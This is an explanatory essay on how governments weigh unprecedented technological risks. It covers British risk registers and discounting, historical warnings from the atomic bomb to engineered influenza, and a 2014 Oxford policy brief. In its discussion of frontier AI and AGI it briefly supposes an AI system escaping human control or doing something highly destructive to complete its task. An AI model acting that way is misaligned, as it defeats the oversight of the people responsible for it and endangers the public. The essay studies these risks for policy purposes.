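# How policymakers have been asked to weigh technological risks of unprecedented scale

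## What makes a technological risk unprecedented?

A technological risk is unprecedented when a new technology could cause harm that is larger than, or different in kind from, any on record, so nobody can calculate its probability from past events. Nuclear war is the oldest example. Later examples are engineered pathogens, deliberate interference with the climate (geoengineering) and advanced artificial intelligence. In each case, before any disaster had occurred, scientists and research groups asked governments to act.

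"Unprecedented Technological Risks", a 2014 brief by researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, presented British policymakers with roughly the following decision. An official is asked to spend money now to guard against an event that has never happened and may never happen. Other people want the same money for hospitals and flood walls, where she can count the patients and the flooded houses. If she funds the work and the event never happens, she will probably never learn whether the money did any good, whereas refusing would have made her look prudent.

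### Who does the asking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. In the mid-2010s, the institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran a small policy unit called the Global Priorities Project, which no longer exists.

Four other organisations were still operating when Oxford closed the institute. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and how to reduce them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett set up in 2011, leans towards formal risk analysis. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises the British government on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biology. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit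 founded in 2014, funds research and campaigns publicly, mostly about AI.

People who warn about technological risks sometimes also sit on the bodies that hear those warnings. Martin Rees (Lord Rees of Ludlow), the astronomer who helped found CSER, was on the House of Lords committee that took the centre's evidence on extreme risk.

### Four overlapping terms

In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues define a *global catastrophic risk* as one that could bring significant loss of life or value across the whole world. A war fought with biological weapons is an example. They admit that the category has no clear boundary. Some key works set the threshold at the death of at least a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, while others set it at 10 million deaths, so two experts can use the term correctly with thresholds that differ by a factor of eighty.

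An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that left no survivors would be the clearest example. People could rebuild after a global catastrophe, but not after an existential one.

*Extreme risk* is the milder term, and it has two meanings. Avin and colleagues use it only for the two categories above. The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) uses it much more broadly, for any high-impact event that would damage many parts of society and stop a government from meeting its strategic aims, even if the event stayed within one region. A solar storm that disabled satellite navigation and power supplies for weeks would meet the Lords' definition, but it would meet the narrower one only if the knock-on deaths ran into many millions.

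Civil servants use the term *low-probability, high-impact risk* for events they judge unlikely but very damaging. The standard British example is the failure of the entire national electricity grid.

A single disease can fit most of these categories, depending on how many people it kills. If it kills 50,000 people in Britain and few elsewhere, it is an extreme risk by the Lords' definition but not by CSER's. At 20 million deaths worldwide, it is a global catastrophe by the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. If it kills everybody, it fits all three categories. The fourth label depends on likelihood, and a pandemic may not qualify. The UK government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25% over five years, which is not a low probability.

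The choice among terms such as "extreme" and "existential" is partly a matter of *framing*, meaning the words, comparisons and numbers a speaker uses to present a risk. A minister who calls a risk "extreme" commits to less than one who calls it "existential".

None of the four terms means the same as "unprecedented". Avin and colleagues point out that the Black Death would count as a global catastrophe, so catastrophes of that size have precedents. Existential catastrophes, by definition, have none in human history. A technological risk can also be unprecedented in its cause. Medieval plague is evidence that disease can kill a large share of a population, but it provides very little evidence about how often somebody will build and release a pathogen, because the people, tools and motives involved did not exist in 1348.

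### How a government weighs a flood

British practice is well documented and illustrates the ordinary method fairly well. It begins with a *risk register*, a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, ranked by likelihood and impact. The UK government keeps a classified register, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and publishes a public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which contains 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. Each risk has an owner, usually a department, that must assess it.

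The owner first writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, which is the worst version of the event that planners still judge plausible. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

Officials then score the risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. This is the chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious threats, which change faster. The impact score covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The two scores determine the risk's place on a grid. On the 2026 grid, flooding has a "significant" impact, one step below "catastrophic", and a likelihood of 1–5%.

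To decide how much to spend on a risk, officials need money values as well as its place on a grid. The basic quantity is the *expected loss*, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A flood that would cost £500 million and has a 1% chance of happening in any year carries an expected loss of £5 million a year. The Environment Agency's *Estimating potential economic costs of flooding* (2026) calculates expected losses for England. Its modellers simulate floods from the frequent to the very rare, estimate how deep the water would be inside each type of property, and use standard curves to convert depth into damage. They then combine the results into an average annual loss of about £1.1 billion for rivers and the sea, and £1.2 billion for surface water.

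A flood wall is worth building if it prevents more damage than it costs. East Devon District Council's *Appendix I Economic Appraisal* compares the benefits and costs of a coastal scheme over a hundred years. The scheme would better protect 113 households from flooding and 59 from erosion. Its whole-life benefits came to £196.17 million against costs of £20.05 million, a ratio of 9.8 to 1.

Most of those benefits lie decades ahead, and officials reduce them by a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits when valuing them today. In HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the rate for the first thirty years is the sum of three parts:

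r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is plain impatience, the preference for having a benefit sooner. L is an allowance for "catastrophic risk", unpredictable disruption that the appraisal does not otherwise cover. The last part reflects growing wealth. If people's consumption rises by 2% a year (g), an extra pound will matter less to them later, and μ measures how much less. A benefit in year t is then worth 1/(1.035)^t of its face value. If a wall prevents £1 million of damage in year 30, that benefit is worth about £356,000 today. The Treasury lowers the rate to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, but £1 million in year 100 is still worth only about £51,000 today.

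Small changes in the discount rate therefore make a large difference to the value of long-term benefits. The UK government's *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance* valued a benefit of £1,000 a year for a century at £17,600 under the Treasury's old flat rate of 6%, and at £29,900 under the rates that replaced it in 2003.

### Where the method gives out

Floods and new technologies both have incomplete records, but the gaps are larger for newer technologies. The Environment Agency acknowledges that in most places nobody has ever recorded the rarest floods, so its modellers have to simulate them. They can still draw on smaller floods on the same river, larger floods on other rivers, and a good understanding of how water behaves. Someone estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic has some similar evidence, since natural outbreaks show how diseases spread. Someone estimating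 the chance that an AI system escapes human control has less evidence to use.

A lack of precedent first affects the likelihood score. Without frequencies, an official must rely on expert judgement, and the experts may disagree by orders of magnitude. That disagreement doesn't show at the bottom of the British scale, where every probability below 0.2% scores 1. A one-in-600 chance and a one-in-a-billion chance therefore get the same score, but if the event would cost £1 trillion, the expected loss is about £1.7 billion in the first case and £1,000 in the second.

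The reasonable worst case causes a different problem because it leaves out highly unlikely extremes, which can account for most of the expected harm. Leaving them out makes sense for floods, where they add little to the total. But suppose a pathogen, once loose, had a 99% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion. The expected toll would be about 11 million deaths, 10 million of them from the less likely outcome. A planner who excluded that outcome as unreasonable would leave out about nine-tenths of the risk. The Lords committee found a similar bias against unlikely but severe events in the UK's risk assessment as a whole.

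A five-year window suits a hazard that could strike next winter but fits badly with a technology that may become dangerous in fifteen years. In response, the government classes some long-term challenges that gradually erode security or the economy as *chronic* risks and assesses them by a separate method. These include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. Departments must also show how chronic risks feed into sudden emergencies, such as cyber attacks that AI makes faster. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't fit a sudden and unprecedented disaster from *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), which is neither a gradual erosion nor a worse version of a familiar emergency.

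An existential risk also offers no chance to learn from failure, because the first failure is the last one. With other risks, the government can use past failures, as it did when it drew on the 2025 power cuts across Spain and Portugal and the global IT outage of July 2024 for several changes to the 2026 register. Flood engineers likewise improve their designs after each bad winter. For existential risks, Avin and colleagues conclude that any response has to come before the loss, which means that officials must pay for a defence that no disaster has tested.

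The size of the loss is the hardest part to handle. Flood damage in England is limited to the properties in the water's path, of which there are about 6.3 million. A national power cut already scores 5, the maximum, on the impact scale, so human extinction could score no higher. Measuring the loss in money creates the opposite problem, because nobody has agreed on an upper limit for the value of humanity's survival. If that value can be arbitrarily large, multiplying it by even a tiny probability can give a figure that exceeds every flood budget in the country. Cost-benefit analysis then no longer helps an official choose between projects, because the answer depends almost entirely on an assumed value.

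The possibility of catastrophe enters the Treasury's discounting formula as L, a reason to count future benefits less. This is reasonable for a flood wall, since a disaster might make the wall useless. But when a programme is meant to prevent that disaster, the formula treats the risk as fixed even though the programme aims to reduce it. Freeman and Groom (2026) make a related point in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report to the Treasury. They propose a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects but only 1.5% for what they call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness, because such schemes provide their benefits when society is poorest and needs the help most. At 1.5%, a benefit of £1 million in year 30 is worth about £640,000 today, compared with £356,000 under the February 2026 guidance. They also think standard discounting is unsuitable beyond 125 years, where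 they want an explicit analysis of welfare, and for irreversible losses such as extinction, though they discuss those losses only in relation to the natural environment.

Another weakness of national budgets is that preventing a worldwide catastrophe is a *global public good*, which benefits everyone whoever pays for it. East Devon's households will get most of the protection from their wall, but a country that pays to make laboratories safer gets only a fraction of the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to act.

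Avin and colleagues at CSER suggest a partial way round the missing frequencies. They would break a catastrophe into three components: the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and the reasons why people fail to stop it. For a pandemic, these would be the human body, transport networks and human contact, and slow detection. Officials can study each component before a catastrophe happens. They can also use *horizon scanning*, the organised search for early signs of future threats and opportunities, which the centre wants governments to do regularly and openly. These methods can help officials find weaknesses to repair, but they don't provide the probability that the ordinary method requires.

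## How did governments answer earlier warnings?

Officials have had to act without such a probability several times since 1939. The five best-known cases concern the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, particle colliders and laboratory-made influenza.

### The atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that new work by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard might soon turn uranium into an important source of energy (*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein, 1939). He called powerful new bombs "conceivable -- though much less certain", and gave the example of a single bomb, carried by boat, that might destroy a whole port (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His evidence was a manuscript, some months of laboratory work on fission, and the news that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had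 seized.

Einstein's requests were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments. He worried that Germany would get the technology first, and he didn't ask anyone to hold it back.

Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt only in mid-October, after war had broken out in Europe, according to the introduction to *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee under Lyman Briggs. Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009) describes the committee as slowly becoming the Manhattan Project. Its first grant was $6,000, and large sums followed only after British physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb small enough for an aircraft would work. Roosevelt considered Einstein's letter promptly, but the decision to build the bomb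 probably owed more to that later and better calculation.

The fear behind the letter was also mistaken, since Germany never came close to a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying afterwards that he would never have lifted a finger had he known this. The two American bombs killed more than 200,000 people.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, one of the atomic bomb's designers, warned his colleagues that a nuclear explosion might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to ignite the next layer of air and eventually the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that such a fire was "incredibly impossible".

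Konopinski, Teller and C. Marvin set out the calculation in report LA-602. IFPAN, the physics institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences, dates the report to April 1946, nine months after the first nuclear test, though people often describe it as a wartime document. The scientists who went ahead with that test must have relied on earlier versions of the work.

The calculation compares how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei release energy with how fast hot electrons radiate it away through the surrounding air, which is transparent to the radiation. A fire can spread only if energy is released faster than it is lost. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such energies, so the three physicists assumed that the nuclei react about as often as their size allows. They assumed the worst case wherever a measurement was missing.

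The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. They estimated that heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. They thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, but that in a very large fireball the electrons would lose even more energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

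"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. But it also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. The paper's conclusions were less certain than Bethe remembered. The project was secret, so the people building the bomb also decided that it was safe to test.

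### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread a new disease.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The group, which included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the bacterial method, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group had almost no experimental data and admitted that the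 risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting.

Researchers seem to have kept to the pause until the meeting at Asilomar, California, which the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* dates to 24–27 February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), described two kinds of precaution. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The statement said that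 some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait for better containment. Another version, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), predicted that the research would revolutionise molecular biology.

The NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976, and an encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar Conference*, describes the Asilomar rules as their model. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money. Congress considered bills to extend them to private companies but passed none. Researchers then tested some of the feared events. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages.

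Asilomar is the favourite example of advocates of early action. It did succeed, but under unusually favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and the pause delayed them by less than a year. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so Asilomar provides little evidence about how scientists would settle those harder questions.

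### Nanotechnology

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked for much more in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might copy themselves, so that one error or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up certain lines of research altogether.

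His nanotechnology example came from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined tiny machines that built things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such a machine got loose and could feed on ordinary organic matter, its descendants might consume the living world and leave what became known as "grey goo". The idea was alarming because the machines' numbers would double with each round of copying. With unlimited material and energy, a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram and its copies, doubling every hour, would together weigh more than a million tonnes in under four days.

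Nobody had built such a machine or knew how to. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that it was impossible. He said the mechanical fingers needed to place single atoms would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick for the space available and liable to stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that his design used no such fingers and pointed out that living cells already build complicated molecules, but the two men never agreed.

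The American government did the opposite of what Joy wanted. President Bill Clinton had announced a national nanotechnology programme in January 2000, and in 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years. In Britain, press reports that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo helped make nanotechnology a political subject. In June 2003 the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the technology.

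*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, the two academies' July 2004 report, found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The academies were more concerned about particles already on sale. A substance that is harmless in bulk may be toxic as particles a few millionths of a millimetre across, because small particles have far more surface for their mass and can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. The academies wanted regulators to treat such particles as new chemicals, and factories and laboratories to avoid releasing them until researchers knew more. They also asked for a dedicated research centre. In 2005 the government accepted much of the regulatory advice but declined to fund the centre.

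I doubt that Joy would have counted this as an answer. The academies had turned from a danger that nobody could test to one that toxicologists could study in rats, which ministers found easier to act on. That was a sensible use of public money in 2004, but it did nothing to settle whether self-replicating machines are possible in the long run.

### Particle colliders

Particle colliders drive beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before two of the largest started, critics asked whether the collisions might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, first circulated beams in 2008. The critics wanted the laboratories to leave the machines off until there was better proof that they were safe, and some went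 to court.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters feared from particle collisions. A collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light. It might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might make a black hole that swallowed the planet.

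Physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays already strike the Moon and the stars with more energy than any collider can produce, and both have survived. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983. It is incomplete, because debris from a cosmic ray impact flies off at high speed, while debris from a head-on collision in a collider may move slowly enough to stay and react. For RHIC, a team of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strange matter these collisions made would eventually fall into stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars sets an upper limit on the risk. The team put that risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

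Ord and his co-authors, then all at the Future of Humanity Institute, objected to taking such a figure at face value. A safety report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. The full probability is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following if it is:

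P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

One in a thousand is a fair estimate of the flaw rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. The RHIC argument needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would contribute. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

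In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom also pointed out a flaw in the RHIC argument. If collisions could destroy planets, only people on surviving planets would be around to look at the evidence. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. Their new limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the correction did not reveal a larger danger.

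Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as easily make the true risk smaller when probabilities are moderate, but they argue that a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They reject the complaint that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two fears cancel. They also apply the method to their own argument and find that even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion figure should still rise to about one in ten million.

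The weak point in their argument is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. They chose one in a thousand as an illustration and concede that nobody really knows the value. If it were one in a million, the total in the example would be only two in a billion, and the report's figure would be nearly right. Their argument therefore gives good reason to distrust very small probability estimates, but it can't be used to calculate better ones.

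A safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments. For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons to think that any black holes it made would not endanger the Earth. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago, yet it has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments were fully independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. These three share some physics, so combining them reduces the chance of error by less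 than that.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

Ord and colleagues also asked how safe the LHC would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive, limiting expected deaths to 1,000 would require a risk of disaster below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to stay below 0.15%. They wanted specialists from outside physics to examine that question before CERN relied on its report. CERN went ahead, and American courts dismissed the critics' case. Both colliders have run for years without harm, as would be expected whether the risk was one in a million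 or one in a billion.

### Engineered influenza

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

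In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details of the methods out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work the next month and kept it up for about a year. During the pause, the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full in 2012.

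The White House waited until October 2014 to pause new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible. By then, critics could point to accidents from that summer, when American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing this work had a 0.01–0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier put the risk many orders of magnitude lower. Both sides had records of ordinary laboratory infections, but none of an altered flu virus escaping and spreading. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case.

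U.S. rules on gain-of-function research are now much stricter. After an executive order from President Donald Trump in May 2025, NIH (2025) ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in certain foreign countries and suspended support for it elsewhere. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes the funding ban permanent and replaces a 2024 policy (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law-firm summary, describes a shift from lists of named pathogens to a test that can apply to any biological agent.

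The ban covers experiments that meet two conditions. They must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or able to infect new species. They must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, reads it as covering the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments.

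Work that only might produce such an outcome can still be funded if an independent review body recommends it. Scientists who find that their work is banned must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or they may lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the government says extending it would require a new law.

Much of this has yet to start. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the review body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance. The policy allows 180 days for that guidance, until mid-January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the starting date and reports experts' fears that the ban will weaken preparation for outbreaks. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*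 (2026), reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules think the wording is too vague. Their complaint has some merit because the policy sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial risk". Officials still have to judge that risk without an agreed probability, fifteen years after the ferret experiments.

### What made the difference

| Warning | Request | Could anyone calculate or test the danger? | Did those warning control the technology? |
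|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939 | Official contact, uranium, research money | Only roughly until 1941 | No |
| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | An answer before the first test | Yes, with key measurements missing | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A pause on two types of experiment, then guidelines | Yes, by experiment | Largely |
| Grey goo, 2000 | An end to whole fields of research | No | No |
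| Colliders, 1999–2008 | Leave the machines off | By calculation and astronomy | No |
| Altered H5N1, 2011 | Withhold the details, stop the work | Only by disputed estimates | No |

Making a specific request helped, but it was not enough. Berg's group named two types of experiment and got a pause, while Joy got nothing when he asked for whole fields to be abandoned. But the collider critics also made a very clear request, and they lost. Cost may explain more than specificity does. Roosevelt could satisfy Einstein with a committee and a few thousand dollars, whereas CERN would have had to leave a finished machine worth billions idle.

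The speed of a response depended most on who controlled the technology. Biologists in 1974 and flu researchers in 2012 could stop their own work within weeks, without waiting for a law. But people who can stop a project usually want it to continue, which gives them a conflict of interest. The bomb's designers and the collider physicists had this conflict when they assessed the dangers of their own work, though they may well have judged them correctly.

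Testing let governments change course. The NIH could relax its DNA guidelines as results came in, and British ministers could regulate particles that toxicologists could study. With altered flu viruses, a decisive test would mean causing the accident people feared. Policy on those viruses seems to have followed events more than arguments. The 2014 pause came after laboratory accidents, and the 2025 order came after a pandemic that some people blame on this kind of research, as the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* notes.

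These five cases cannot establish any of this as a rule. They were chosen because they are famous, and warnings that officials quietly ignored or acted on rarely become famous. All five come largely from the United States and Western Europe. They also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a clear request or a low cost.

A record without disasters also cannot show whether the warnings about accidents were right or whether the rules did any good, because luck alone can produce one. Five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of ending in disaster, would all pass harmlessly 59% of the time. The problem that Tegmark and Bostrom identified also applies to the fears about the burning atmosphere and the colliders, since nobody would have survived to record the disaster if either fear had come true.

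## What did researchers ask of governments in 2014?

Apart from Joy's essay, each earlier warning concerned a single technology. In September 2014, seven researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, among them the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, asked governments to prepare for several technologies at once, including some not yet built. They did so in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a twelve-page policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute. Ord and another of the seven, Nick Beckstead, also wrote a chapter on the subject for a British government publication that year. The brief's argument has six steps.

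### 1. Nuclear weapons set the precedent

The first atomic bomb was about a thousand times more destructive than earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times more powerful again. The bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's letter. The seven authors think humanity has been lucky to avoid a nuclear catastrophe and should not rely on luck with every later technology.

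The atomic bomb proves that a technology can create a global danger quickly, but one case is poor evidence of how often this happens. Thousands of inventions since 1945 have created no comparable danger, and the paper does not compare the bomb with any of them. The bomb also arrived quickly because a government at war wanted it and paid for it. It is therefore a better guide to arms races than to accidents in civilian laboratories, although the paper warns of both.

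### 2. Four technologies could be as dangerous

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and systems. Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can become, but an engineer could try to combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. The paper quotes a scenario by the American judge Richard Posner in which a terrorist leaves aerosol dispensers of incurable smallpox in major airports. Almost everyone dies before anyone finds a vaccine, and the few survivors in remote places soon die too. Each of the three properties exists in nature, but one organism may not be able to have them all, because improving one may weaken another.

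Geoengineering could include pumping sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" describes this as already within reach and warns that one country might do it alone as global warming gets worse. The paper lists drought, acid rain and ozone depletion as possible results, but does not explain how these harms would add up to a global catastrophe. It also does not compare them with the harm from leaving the warming unchecked, which is the comparison a government would have to make.

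Distributed manufacturing means making products without central factories. By 2014, people had already used 3D printers to make working guns. The paper's extreme case is a small home machine that builds almost anything atom by atom, which would make arms control much harder and could set off an arms race. That machine is close to the one Drexler imagined, but the paper mentions neither Smalley's objections to it nor the British academies' sceptical 2004 report.

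Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can think and plan across every field that humans can. The authors wrote that it existed only in very primitive forms. Since software can be copied, edited and run at high speed, they thought AGI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. Whoever controlled it could then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It might also do something highly destructive by accident, if that was a way to complete its task. The advantages of software are good reasons to expect progress to speed up, but they don't show by how much. Even a very capable system might have to wait for new chips or experimental results.

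### 3. They may be harder to control than nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons require uranium-235 or plutonium-239, rare materials that governments can guard. According to the paper, some experts find the new technologies more worrying because they need no such material, so small countries and even terrorist groups might acquire them.

This is most convincing for synthetic biology, which may require much less knowledge and equipment than a nuclear programme. But equipment is not the only obstacle. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons killed nobody.

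The claim fits the other technologies less well. Cooling the planet would take years of flights that other governments could easily detect. With AGI, the main worry in the paper is that a single group or nation will get far ahead, which is almost the opposite of a technology that anyone can obtain. The paper also compares the human brain with the leading supercomputers, which were few and expensive. If AGI needed machines of that kind, governments could monitor them much as they monitor uranium.

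The authors also warn on their opening page that distributed manufacturing could spread nuclear weapons much more widely. This warning is hard to reconcile with their view that scarce materials keep those weapons under control, because a 3D printer cannot make uranium-235. They may have been thinking of machines that could build enrichment equipment, but they never describe how the weapons would spread.

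### 4. Markets and elections provide too little protection

Protection from a worldwide disaster is a global public good, and the researchers add that a lack of precedent makes it even harder to fund. In an ordinary market, a few speculators can price an event that has never happened, but governments that share the cost of a public good must first agree on how seriously to take the risk, which is much harder.

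Regulation is also politically difficult because it imposes costs on particular industries, which lobby against it, while its benefits are spread thinly across the population and mostly go unnoticed when the rules work. Many of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot vote, so politicians who face an election within a few years have little reason to act for them.

Governments might neglect a real danger for these reasons, but they would have the same reasons to neglect an imaginary one, so the reasons don't show that a danger is real. Lobbying can also favour protection, because companies that sell vaccines and scientists who study a threat both gain when ministers take it seriously. The theory of public goods explains why countries would spend too little on protection. But if the possible harm is as large as the authors believe, a big country's own share of the benefit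 could justify substantial spending without any international agreement, so the theory doesn't explain why countries would spend almost nothing.

### 5. Waiting may leave too little time

Technology can advance unexpectedly fast. If governments wait until a dangerous technology is about to arrive, they may have no time to write rules or agree on them with other countries. Researchers therefore asked governments to act even when no breakthrough seemed imminent.

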